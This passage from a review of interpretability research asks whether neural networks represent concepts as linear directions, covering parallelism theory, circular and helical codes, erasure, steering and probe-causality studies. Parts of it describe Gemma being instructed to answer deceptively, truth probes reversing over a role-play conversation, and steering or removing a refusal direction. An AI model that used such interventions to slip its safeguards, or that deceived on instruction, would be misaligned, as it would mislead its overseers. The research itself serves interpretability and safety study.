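The formula combines two explanations of linear structure. Order already in the data makes νx small, and using a concept consistently makes νy small. If either is zero, the final parallelism is perfect. Jiang and colleagues' theorem about gradient descent predicts perfect alignment in the limit, but here alignment stays imperfect when both the inputs and the targets contain an interaction.

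### Overshoot and starting weights

The equations also explain why parallelism can rise above its final value during training. Let p be the squared strength of shape in the hidden layer and q that of the interaction, so that α = (p − q)/(p + q). In suitable units of time, the two grow at the rates

p/(1 + p)² for shape

νxνy · q/(1 + q)² for the interaction

While p and q are small, both grow exponentially. With νxνy = 0.04, the rate for shape is 25 times the rate for the interaction, so p becomes much larger than q. Once p is large, little error remains for shape to correct, and its growth slows to about 1/p. The interaction then partly catches up. After a long time t, p is close to √(2t) and q is close to 0.2 × √(2t), which gives the final value of 0.67.

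Solving the equations for two sets of starting weights, both with q at half of p, gives these values of α:

| Training time | Very small weights (p starts at 0.001) | Larger weights (p starts at 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.685 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.785 |
| 1,000 | 0.750 | 0.719 |
| 10,000 | 0.686 | 0.683 |
| limit | 0.667 | 0.667 |

A network that starts with very small weights has almost perfect parallelism for a long time before losing it. Yang and colleagues prove that this period grows without limit as the starting weights shrink. A concept could therefore look perfectly linear in a trained network only because training stopped before the parallelism disappeared, so inferring νx or νy from measured parallelism is risky.

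### More layers

With L hidden layers, the interaction ratio in the last one is νx^(1/(L+1)) × νy^(L/(L+1)). The ratio falls from νx in the inputs to νy in the targets in L + 1 steps, each dividing it by the same factor, and the last step occurs in the readout. In the example with one hidden layer, the ratio goes from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.08. With six hidden layers, each step divides it by only 1.3, but six of the seven steps come before the readout. Parallelism therefore rises from 0.44 in the first hidden layer to about 0.81 in the last, where the ratio is 0.104. Adding more layers brings parallelism in the last one closer to the targets' 0.85. Depth has this effect only because the targets are more parallel than the inputs, and it would lower parallelism in the last hidden layer if the inputs were more parallel.

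These solutions make strong assumptions: the readout is always the best possible one for the current hidden layer, the parts for shape, colour and interaction are at right angles, and all layers in deep networks grow in step. Yang and colleagues therefore also trained small image networks with ReLUs on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres. Parallelism at the end of training was higher in networks with more layers, and higher in later layers than in earlier ones. Larger starting weights lowered the maximum parallelism reached during training. These effects go in the directions the theory predicts, which is weaker support than matching numbers would be.

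### What a nonlinearity does to parallelism

In the French-and-questions network, a ReLU lowered the parallelism of French from 1 to 0.5. Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this effect, which they call the attenuation law. In an infinitely wide layer, the parallelism of the neurons' values equals the parallelism of the preactivations multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. The proof covers the ReLU, the leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative values instead of removing them) and the error function, an S-shaped curve.

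The ReLU case shows why. If the preactivation vectors of two objects have a cosine similarity of ρ, the similarity of their neuron values is

g(ρ) = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)]/π

Suppose that objects differing in one concept have a similarity of 0.5 and objects differing in both have a similarity of 0. For vectors of equal length, the parallelism of shape is a fraction. Its numerator is the similarity of a red square and a blue square minus that of a red square and a blue circle. Its denominator is 1 minus the similarity of a red square and a red circle. Before the ReLU, the parallelism is (0.5 − 0)/(1 − 0.5) = 1. The ReLU raises 0 to 0.32 and 0.5 to 0.61 but leaves 1 unchanged, so the parallelism becomes (0.61 − 0.32)/(1 − 0.61), or about 0.74. It falls because the ReLU narrows the gap between low similarities more than the gap between high ones.

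The law can fail in a narrow layer. If the effect of shape differs between the two colours in only one neuron, and that neuron's preactivation is always negative, a ReLU sets its output to zero, which removes the inconsistency and increases parallelism. The proof avoids such cases by assuming that a layer has infinitely many neurons with independent random weights. Because this assumption already implies mixed neurons, the law can explain why a layer's activations are less orderly than its preactivations, but not why a single neuron responds to several concepts.

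The law is consistent with the finding that parallelism rises with depth, because later layers can restore it. But a ReLU also limits what training can achieve. In a network without nonlinearities, targets with νy = 0 guarantee perfect parallelism. With a ReLU, under some further symmetry assumptions, Yang and colleagues find that this holds only if νx is at most 1. If νx is 3, their formula gives a final preactivation parallelism of only 0.12, so consistent use of a concept is not enough to overcome badly tangled inputs.

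### Tests on image models, language models and monkeys

If nonlinearities reduce parallelism, removing one from a trained model should increase it. Yang and colleagues tested this on DINOv3, an image model from Meta with 24 blocks of layers. They removed the nonlinearity from one block at a time and measured the parallelism of shape in the residual stream just after that block. Parallelism rose or stayed the same at every block.

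They also removed the nonlinearity from the last block of the language model Gemma 4 E2B. The concepts were 18 changes of language, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs for each. Parallelism, measured as the average cosine similarity between the changes for different word pairs, rose for all 18 concepts, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average. Probes fitted on half of the pairs and tested on the rest improved from 94.4% to 95.3%. Only the probe for French and Spanish got worse, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

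Probes can be this accurate with a parallelism of only 0.207 because averaging over many word pairs cancels most of what differs from one pair to the next. Each change then has a cosine similarity of about √0.207, or 0.45, with the average direction, which is enough for a good probe.

The improvement in accuracy is small, and the test does not match the theorem closely. Both models use the GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU that the proof does not cover, and Yang and colleagues measured the residual stream rather than a layer immediately before and after its nonlinearity. They also did not measure νx or νy, so the test provides no evidence about the formula for the final parallelism.

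For the effect of depth, they turned to existing recordings from two macaques that had viewed pictures of boats, tables, fruits and animals. These categories combine two concepts, since tables and animals have limbs while fruits and animals are natural. The inferior temporal cortex (IT) comes after area V4 in the visual system, so the theory predicts higher parallelism there. With 88 recording sites from each area, parallelism was about 0.68 higher in IT for both concepts. Probes fitted in one context and tested in the other gave the following accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

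| Concept | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|
| Has limbs | 37.1% | 59.9% |
| Natural | 38.9% | 65.5% |

The scores below 50% in V4 suggest that directions in V4 partly reverse between contexts. Transfer in IT is better, but still modest. The comparison is weak evidence for this theory in particular, because one of the two monkeys contributed only 18 of the V4 sites, and most accounts of vision also predict that IT is better organised by object category than V4.

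### When the training loss concentrates on a concept

Another kind of evidence comes from training. In the study where their probes for subject–verb agreement improved as Pythia-410M learned, Wang and colleagues also asked when the next-token loss was most sensitive to a concept's directions. At each checkpoint, they calculated the gradient of the loss, which shows how small changes to an activation vector would affect it. They then measured the share of the squared gradient that lay in the subspace defined by a probe's weights.

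Larger subspaces capture more of the gradient by chance, so Wang and colleagues compared this share with that of a random subspace of the same size. In 1,000 dimensions, for example, a random 15-dimensional subspace captures 1.5% on average. If a concept's subspace captures 6%, that is four times as much, or two doublings, so its score is 2. They then subtracted the score for a control task and called the result Concept Energy.

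They followed 12 concepts, including parts of speech, types of named entity and word frequency. In Pythia-410M, the first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in the probe's accuracy (corrected with a control task) for 11 of the 12. In Pythia-1B it did so for nine. The result depends on how they define the moment of concentration, though:

| Moment of concentration | Pythia-410M: before, together, after | Pythia-1B: before, together, after |
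|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11, 1, 0 | 9, 2, 1 |
| Highest peak | 8, 2, 2 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Half of the total reached | 4, 5, 3 | 4, 5, 3 |

The first peak is a reasonable way to find when learning begins, but it biases the estimate toward an early date. About 45% of the curves for single layers had more than one peak, so training often returned to a concept after probes could already read it.

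Using the same probes to define the subspace and to measure readability could also create a link between the two. Wang and colleagues checked this for parts of speech in Pythia-410M by fitting separate probes on two halves of the data. The two events still coincided, as they had in the main analysis. But parts of speech was the only concept in that model for which the peak had not come first, so the check provides little evidence about the other 11 concepts.

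The early peaks fit the idea that training creates readable directions, rather than high dimensions alone providing them, but they are not specific evidence for reuse. A large gradient along a direction shows that changes there would affect the loss, but Wang and colleagues caution that it does not show that the model uses the concept. They also did not compare a concept's directions across contexts. Measuring how parallel those directions are at the same checkpoints would show whether they start out separate and merge during training or are shared from the start.

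## The view that linear structure is only part of what networks represent

The explanations so far all start from the observation that many concepts have directions. Sceptics accept this but doubt that directions describe everything a network represents. Researchers who search with linear methods will mostly find linear structure, and a linear probe can score well on a concept that the network stores in some other shape. Several groups have therefore looked for concepts that have no single direction of their own, and have found some in networks ranging from small recurrent ones to commercial language models.

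### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a network places the days of the week in order around a circle of radius 1, about 51° apart. A linear probe that reads only the plane of this circle divides it with a single straight line. To separate Wednesday from the other days, we project every day onto Wednesday's direction. Wednesday scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday score 0.62, and the other days score less, so a threshold of 0.8 works. A line can also separate the weekend, or any other run of consecutive days, from the rest.

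No line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days on the circle, because a line crosses a circle at most twice and this division needs six crossings. The best linear probe gets two days wrong, for example by accepting every day from Monday to Friday. A line can produce only 44 of the 128 ways to label seven days yes or no, which are the 42 runs of one to six consecutive days plus "all" and "none". Cover's formula gives the same number for seven points and three adjustable numbers.

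A probe for "weekend" would therefore be perfectly accurate without revealing that the days form a circle. Its success would not justify changing days by adding fixed vectors, because adding Wednesday's vector to Sunday's gives a point between Monday and Tuesday, at less than half the circle's radius.

These limits apply to a circle made from a single wave that repeats once a week. A network may also add faster waves (see the discussion of word statistics). With a second wave that repeats twice a week, a probe can produce 114 of the 128 labellings, but it still cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. With a third wave, it can produce all 128. A successful probe for those three days would therefore not rule out a circle either.

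### Circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Joshua Engels and colleagues searched for concepts that networks represent in more than one dimension. They call such a concept irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would count as two concepts if they varied independently. A circle doesn't split this way, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

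Engels and colleagues grouped sparse-autoencoder units with similar directions and scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 for irreducibility. The groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and all three formed circles. They found few other interpretable shapes, and they do not know whether such shapes are rare or their method misses them.

They then gave models questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, the two models got 125 and 143 out of 144. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions right, about as many as guessing would give, so a model can evidently have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

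To test whether Mistral and Llama used their circles, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation vector to a position on the circle. They moved that position to a different day and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answers depended on the angle.

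Defenders of linearity can reply that the circle lies in a plane, which the researchers found with a linear map. Engels and colleagues agree, calling the concept linear because a low-dimensional subspace contains it, and nonlinear only in the sense that one dimension is not enough. Defenders can add that "one day later" is a rotation, so the same matrix moves each day to the next, even though adding a fixed vector can't. But calling the concept linear is informative only if the subspace is small. Any seven points fit into six dimensions, so the testable claim is that two are enough.

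### Numbers on a spiral

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more elaborate curve for the numbers from 0 to 99. They describe the activation vector of a number a as a weighted sum of nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single value of T, this traces a helix, because the point circles while a rises steadily. Linear probes can read parts of this code, such as the cosine for T = 2, which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones.

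The circles are useful for addition. Take 27 + 85. On the circle with T = 10, 27 lies at 252° and 85 at 180°. The angles add up to 432°, which is the same as 72°, the position of 2, and 2 is the last digit of 112. The circle with T = 100 gives 12 in the same way, and the straight component distinguishes 12 from 112. Adding angles takes more than adding vectors, however, because

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

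contains products. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, attention heads bring the two helices together at the last token. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it.

To test this, they ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation vector with the fitted helix for the right one. The table shows how much this raised the correct answer's score at the layer where it worked best. For comparison, they also used the original vector, its nine principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most) and a polynomial in *a*.

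| Task | Original vector | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix performed almost as well as the original vector and better than the principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not perform this well, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. The principal components did better on the last three tasks, which suggests that the vectors contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

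### Why a network might bend a scale

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up token lengths to count the characters in a line. It represents this running count on a curve that bends through several dimensions. Attention heads twist such curves to estimate how much room is left on the line. The model arranges the resulting estimates so that a linear boundary separates cases where it should break the line from cases where it should continue.

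A character count could lie on a straight line, but a curve may help neurons detect particular counts. A neuron with one cut-off on a straight line can detect "more than 80 characters" but not "about 80", because it cannot exclude both lower and higher counts. It can exclude both if the counts lie on a curve, just as a line can separate Wednesday from the other days on a circle. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues found families of sparse-autoencoder units that divide up the curve. They compare these units to place cells, neurons in the brain that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

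Curved representations are therefore compatible with the argument that later layers read weighted sums, and may even follow from it. The argument does not imply that every concept with many values lies on a straight line.

Distance along a curve also differs from straight-line distance. In the circle of days, the straight-line distance from Monday to Thursday is only 2.2 times the distance from Monday to Tuesday, but along the circle it is three times as far. Modell and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, argue that cosine similarities can encode a concept's own geometry through the shortest paths along the curve. They report supporting evidence from text embeddings and language-model activations.

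Making a model's representations fit a curve more closely does not necessarily make the model perform better. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a model in which an ideal helix explained 69% of the variation in the vectors for counts from 20 to 150. Fine-tuning the model to match that helix raised the figure to 93%, but its line breaks were off by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 after fine-tuning on line-breaking. Removing the helix's dimensions had little effect at ordinary line widths but did more damage as the lines got longer.

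### Symbols stored by size

Circles and helices fit into small subspaces. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), however, Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a code that does not give each concept its own subspace. They trained GRUs, recurrent networks that read one token at a time and update a single state vector, to repeat random sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. While repeating a sequence, the network received each of its outputs as its next input.

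A version with two symbols shows how the code works. Let A have the vector (1, 0) and B the vector (0, 1), and let the network add the first symbol at full size and the second at a tenth of that size. The four possible sequences then have these states:

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| AA | (1.1, 0) |
| AB | (1, 0.1) |
| BA | (0.1, 1) |
| BB | (0, 1.1) |

The four points lie on a straight line, in the order of the table. A cut-off in the middle separates them by first symbol. The second symbol alternates along the line, so no single cut-off can separate them by that symbol. The network can still recover both symbols by outputting the one with the largest share, subtracting it, and then finding the next. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off the symbols one at a time, like layers. It resembles the code Elhage and colleagues used to pack two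 numbers into one by giving them different decimal places.

The researchers tested which code a GRU used by trying to replace symbols in its state and checking whether it then produced the altered sequence. One method assumed a linear subspace for each position, and another assumed one for each pair of neighbouring symbols. A third added the difference between two symbols' vectors, scaled according to position.

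| Numbers in the state | Sequences repeated correctly | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Scaled by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The third method also works on large networks that have linear subspaces, so its success alone does not prove that a network relies on size. The evidence is much stronger for the two smallest networks, because both linear methods fail on them. In the network with 64 numbers, even a nonlinear probe failed to read the whole sequence at once, but a probe that read and removed the symbols one by one was 98% accurate.

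Lack of space partly explains the onion code. Csordás and colleagues estimate that giving every symbol in every position its own direction would require about 300 directions in 64 dimensions, while the onion code needs only 30. How the network reads its state also matters. Networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs as inputs could not peel off symbols, and they stored each position in its own subspace. This is better evidence than the modular-division experiment that how a network reads its memory shapes its code, because here changing the first changed the second.

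The onion code suits only tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order, and it was no longer the only solution once the networks had enough room. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could use similar codes, since they also store a lot in a limited space, but did not test this.

### Truth over a conversation

The meaning of a concept's direction can also change. In January 2026, Lampinen and colleagues reported that the truth probe reversed after a conversation about the model's consciousness. They balanced their questions so that "yes" was correct as often as "no", and recorded Gemma 3 27B's activation vectors as it processed each possible answer, which let them measure false answers that the model would not have chosen. They fitted the probe on 90% of a set of general questions and held out the rest. A question's margin was the probe's reading for the true answer minus its reading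 for the false one, so a negative margin meant that the probe gave the false answer the higher reading.

Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. Within three exchanges, their first probe's margin between true and false answers to ordinary science questions had become negative, meaning that it scored the false answers higher. The probe may have been detecting the answer the model was expected to give, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, so that it had to find a direction that did not depend on the instruction.

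The improved probe's readings still reversed, but only on questions related to the conversation. This happened in the conversation about consciousness and in another where the model talked about chakras and eventually described itself as a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but one it did take part in had a similar effect. In a scripted debate between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. The reversals appeared about a third of the way through the layers, as soon as a probe could read factuality reliably, and persisted in later layers.

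The probe still separated true from false answers, but in the wrong order, so the result does not show that the representation became nonlinear. A defender of the linear view could say that the direction stands for "true according to the current speaker". Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model is playing a role set by the conversation. This change of label resembles the switch from black and white to "mine" and "yours" in Othello, where interventions confirmed that the new label was right. In this case, however, adding a direction to the activation vectors had very different effects at different points in a conversation, which is hard to reconcile with a direction whose function stays the same.

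### Regions instead of directions

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, question whether a direction can have the same meaning throughout the activation space. In a ReLU network, each neuron divides the space into a part where it is on and a part where it is off. Together, the neurons cut the space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within one polytope, no neuron switches on or off, so the rest of the network just multiplies the activations by a single matrix and adds a constant. The matrix and constant may differ between polytopes.

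This is a problem for the idea that a vector's direction represents which concept is present and its length represents how strongly. Suppose the next layer has two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(y − 1). The input (1, 0.8) gives the output (1, 0). Doubling the input to (2, 1.6) switches on the second neuron and gives (2, 0.6), which points in a different direction from (1, 0). When Black and colleagues scaled up the activation vector for a photograph of a cougar, the image classifier's output changed to "cheetah".

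"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" reports that groups of polytopes can separate the meanings that a polysemantic direction mixes together, and that the density of polytope boundaries reflects the boundaries between categories. But there are too many polytopes to describe one by one, so researchers would have to group them by similarity. A hundred neurons have about 10^30 possible on–off patterns, and although many never occur, the number that do still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

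Black and colleagues concede that polytopes are far harder to reason about than directions and would have to make better predictions to justify their use. They also want to keep directions, since neighbouring regions usually have similar matrices and a direction can therefore keep its meaning across many of them. Their proposal to find the range over which each direction is valid is modest and seems hard to dispute.

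### Fractured concepts

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) challenges the belief that representations improve as networks grow. Its "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis is that gradient descent tends to split the information behind a concept among several redundant functions and entangle them with other functions, so behaviours that should be independent affect one another.

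A model might, for example, count apples with one procedure and coins with another. A probe fitted on both kinds of text could read the count well by averaging two different directions. Probing would reveal the fracture only if researchers fitted the probe on apples and tested it on coins, or measured how parallel the two directions are. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) supports the hypothesis and explains that normal performance tests may miss the problem because two networks can behave identically on ordinary data and still respond differently to an intervention.

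The identifiability theorems limit the possibility of fracture at the last layer. If two models make exactly the same predictions on sufficiently varied text, one cannot be fractured there on that text while the other has exactly parallel directions. The theorems do not rule out fracture in earlier layers or on unfamiliar inputs.

Measurements from trained models give mixed evidence. Partial fracture could explain the low parallelism that Yang and colleagues found for changes of language in Gemma, but so could differences between individual words. In Qwen, however, Zhou's direction for "the second fact" was nearly the same for new names. The number helix also works for both addition and subtraction, so GPT-J does not have entirely separate codes for the two. Because the hypothesis describes a tendency, a few well-shared concepts do not refute it. Testing it would require measuring parallelism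 for a broad sample of concepts, chosen before anyone knows how well they transfer.

### Whether the hypothesis can be wrong

How much these counterexamples matter depends on which hypothesis they are meant to refute. The onion code contradicts Smith's strong form, which covers all concepts. Circles contradict it only if each concept must have a single direction. No counterexample can refute the weak form, which covers only some concepts, because a defender can always say that the concept in question is not one of them.

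Lee and colleagues make this charge in their September 2026 survey and argue that collecting favourable cases does not help much. Two studies of "gender" may concern different concepts, since one compares words such as "king" and "queen" while another uses sentences about nurses. Each new language model also has new activation vectors, whereas physicists can test a hypothesis on the same universe for decades.

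Besides the model, layer, concept and dataset, they therefore want every claim to state a loss ℓ, which measures the probe's error, and a tolerance ε. The concept f is linearly represented if some matrix W and constant b satisfy

average of ℓ(W h(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε

over the inputs x in the dataset, where h(x) is the activation vector.

This definition resolves the argument about circles, because f(x) can be a list of numbers. If f(x) is the day's position on the circle, written as a cosine and a sine, the claim is true for an activation vector that contains the circle. If f(x) is 1 for Monday, Wednesday and Friday and 0 for other days, the claim is false for a vector that contains only the circle. However, the definition does not stop anyone from trying many versions of f and reporting the one that worked. One also cannot infer from a true claim about one model and dataset that it is true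 for another. Lee and colleagues list it as an open problem why some combinations of model, layer, concept and data give linear representations and others do not.

Yao and colleagues instead attribute the trouble to treating a family of claims as a single hypothesis. In their example, Arditi and colleagues added a vector for refusal to the activation vectors at its original length. They also rescaled the vector and removed the activations' component along it. Only the first operation depends on the vector's length, so the two successes support different claims about "the refusal direction".

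The same distinction applies to the days of the week. Attention computes its weights from dot products between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. In standard attention, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by the inverse of its transpose leaves every output unchanged. If the days form a circle among the queries, this multiplication can stretch the circle into a long, thin ellipse. The days still lie in a plane in weekly order, and a straight line can still cut off the same 44 sets of days, but the days are no longer evenly spaced.

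## Whether networks use the directions that probes find

If a concept has a direction because later layers use it, moving the activation vector along that direction should change what the network does. Moving the vector along a direction that exists only because the layer has many dimensions, or because the training text contained a matching pattern, may not affect the output. Experiments that alter activation vectors can therefore provide evidence against the idea that later layers shaped a direction, but they cannot confirm it as easily, because a network may also use a direction that arose for another reason. The view that networks reuse concepts makes the stricter prediction that the same change should work in every context where the network needs the concept.

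These tests are informative mainly before the last layer, because at the last layer a change along almost any direction alters some tokens' scores.

### Erasing a concept

The simplest way to erase a concept is to fit a probe with weights w and subtract each activation vector's component along w:

h′ = h − (w·h/|w|²)w

The probe's reading is then the same for every input. The researcher runs the remaining layers on h′ and measures how much worse the output becomes.

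*Null It Out* (2020) explains that after one subtraction, a new probe can often still recover the concept from h′ better than chance, because several directions each carry part of it. The paper introduced iterative nullspace projection, which fits a new probe to the altered vectors, removes that probe's direction as well, and repeats until new probes can no longer recover the concept.

The three-neuron network from the first section shows the problem. Its French probe has the weights (½, ½, 0). Removing that direction leaves the vector (b − c, c − b, −a + b + c), where a, b and c stand for French, question and money. The third number still depends on French, and a cut-off on it correctly sorts six of the eight kinds of sentence into French and not French. The removal also damages the other two concepts, since no weighted sum of the three numbers now gives b or c alone. Removing the direction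 that French adds, (1, 1, −1), takes French out completely and leaves the other two concepts readable.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports a similar advantage for gender in word vectors. Removing one direction, based on the difference between the two groups' averages, blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method. It also changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

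Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) used erasure in *Amnesic Probing* to find out which properties the language model BERT relies on to predict words. If BERT uses parts of speech, for example, erasing them should make its predictions worse. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

Erasure can exaggerate a concept's importance, because removing many directions also damages other information. Researchers therefore need to compare its effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. Erasure can also understate a concept's importance, because later layers may recover the concept from other positions in the text or from nonlinear traces that a linear probe cannot detect.

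### Adding a direction

A researcher can also add a multiple of a direction to the activation vector and check whether the output changes as predicted, as in the Othello experiments. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which Templeton and colleagues found a sparse-autoencoder unit for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Increasing the unit's activation steered the model towards writing about the bridge.

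Such a success shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the network's activations normally vary along it. The size of the change also matters, because if we add enough of almost any vector at the last layer, the most likely output will be the token whose unembedding vector best matches it. A test is more convincing if it adds no more than the typical difference in activations between inputs with and without the concept.

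### Readable concepts that made little difference

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Linear probes could read many task variables from its internal states, but removing a probe's direction changed the network's behaviour about as little as removing random directions, and far less than intervening on a whole state. As the three-neuron example shows, removing a probe's direction can leave much of the concept in place. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the network does not use the concepts than that it does not depend on those particular directions.

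*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy with different directions, so one cannot tell from accuracy which of these directions, if any, the network uses.

Probes may also read a concept best from vectors that don't affect the network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. These networks keep a separate vector for each part of the image. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the vectors for the objects, but replacing those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. Perhaps the middle vectors held information about individual objects that the network had not yet added up, and by the final layer it had copied the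 total elsewhere.

During training, a concept may also become readable well before the model makes good use of it. In Pythia-410M, Wang and colleagues found that their probe for a verb's number improved fastest at around step 300, while the model's ability to choose grammatical sentences improved fastest at around step 1,400. The probe and the behavioural test used different sentences, so the length of the delay is only approximate.

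### Removing a truth direction

Removing a direction can also have a clear but limited effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. At one layer, a single direction separated true from false statements with a score of 0.98, where guessing gives 0.5. Removing that direction changed 18% of the model's answers.

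They had found this direction by predicting the activation vectors from the labels, so it is closer to the vector that the network adds when a statement is true than to a probe's fitted weights. That may be why removing it had more effect than removing the directions in the puzzle-solving network, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

Tiwari and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation vector into units. If unit i has activation fᵢ and adds the direction dᵢ, the reading is approximately

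w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

They ranked the units by their alignment with the truth direction, |w·dᵢ|, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in fᵢ. The top 200 units in the two rankings had only 22 in common, although chance would give about two. Removing different parts of the vector had these effects:

| Part removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18% |
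| 16 units chosen for alignment and activation together | 18% |
| 16 units that ranked high for both alignment and sensitivity | 12% |
| 16 units best aligned with the truth direction | 6–7% |
| 16 units to which the answer was most sensitive | 5% |
| 16 random units | 1% |

Alignment was a poor guide because it leaves out fᵢ. A perfectly aligned unit contributes nothing to the reading if it is inactive. Removing the best-aligned units took away more than twice as much of the vector's length as removing the units that ranked high on both lists, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the difference.

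When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 units that ranked high on both lists, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and four changed from "False" to "True". The model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, and it did not become more honest. The same changes would occur if the direction only made the model favour the word "True", so the experiment shows that the model uses the direction, but not that the model uses it to represent truth.

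### Tracing a probe's score to its sources

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) asked in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* whether the parts of a model that produce a probe's score also produce the model's text. They replaced the neuron layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with cross-layer transcoders. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but their units reproduce what the neuron layers compute and can contribute to several later layers.

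For each prompt, Palit and colleagues worked backwards from a probe's score and calculated how much each unit had contributed to it. They kept the units that together accounted for 80% of the effect, which formed the probe's graph. They then did the same for the score of the next token. Finally, they removed the units that were in only one graph, or in both, and recorded the change in the probe's score and how often the most likely next token changed. In Gemma they found:

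| Concept and starting score | Units only in the probe's graph | Units in both graphs | Units only in the token's graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 102.5 | 190 units: −61.2, 0% of tokens | 166 units: −66.0, 38% | 347 units: −0.7, 100% |
| Sentiment, 28.3 | 203 units: −40.4, 0% | 174 units: −27.7, 30% | 394 units: +0.4, 100% |
| Reasoning, −21.4 | 130 units: +5.1, 0% | 195 units: +10.2, 17% | 539 units: +0.5, 92% |
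| Truthfulness, 41.9 | 168 units: −12.0, 25% | 190 units: −38.9, 67% | 297 units: 0.0, 100% |

Palit and colleagues' results show that a probe's score can fall steeply while the next token stays the same. They conclude that the circuits that represent a concept are separate from those that generate the text. But by these counts, 46% to 60% of the units in each probe's graph were also in the token's graph. For every concept except sentiment, removing these shared units changed the probe's score more than removing the units found only in the probe's graph.

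Much of the separation also follows from how the units were selected. A unit counted as belonging only to the probe if the tracing found that it had little influence on the next token, so removing it should not change the token. Likewise, removing hundreds of units chosen for their influence on the token should change it. Any of those units in layers after the probe could not have affected the probe's score. The tracing also holds attention weights fixed, so it can miss units that affect the text by changing which positions the model attends to. Removing the same number of random units would be a useful comparison, but the experiment did not include one.

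In Llama, removing units found only in the probe's graph changed no tokens for any concept. The result for truthfulness is very weak evidence, because the probe was only 55% accurate and just 11 units were exclusive to its graph.

The next token may also be the wrong behaviour to measure. After a toxic quotation in a harassment report, the next word might be "removed" whether or not the model has recognised the toxicity. A concept can also guide the text without appearing in it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) uses language models trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf", without saying it. Such a model has to use the secret word to choose a good hint. To find out whether a model uses the concept of toxicity, researchers would need a task whose correct answer depends on whether the text is toxic.

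### Swapping part of a vector between two inputs

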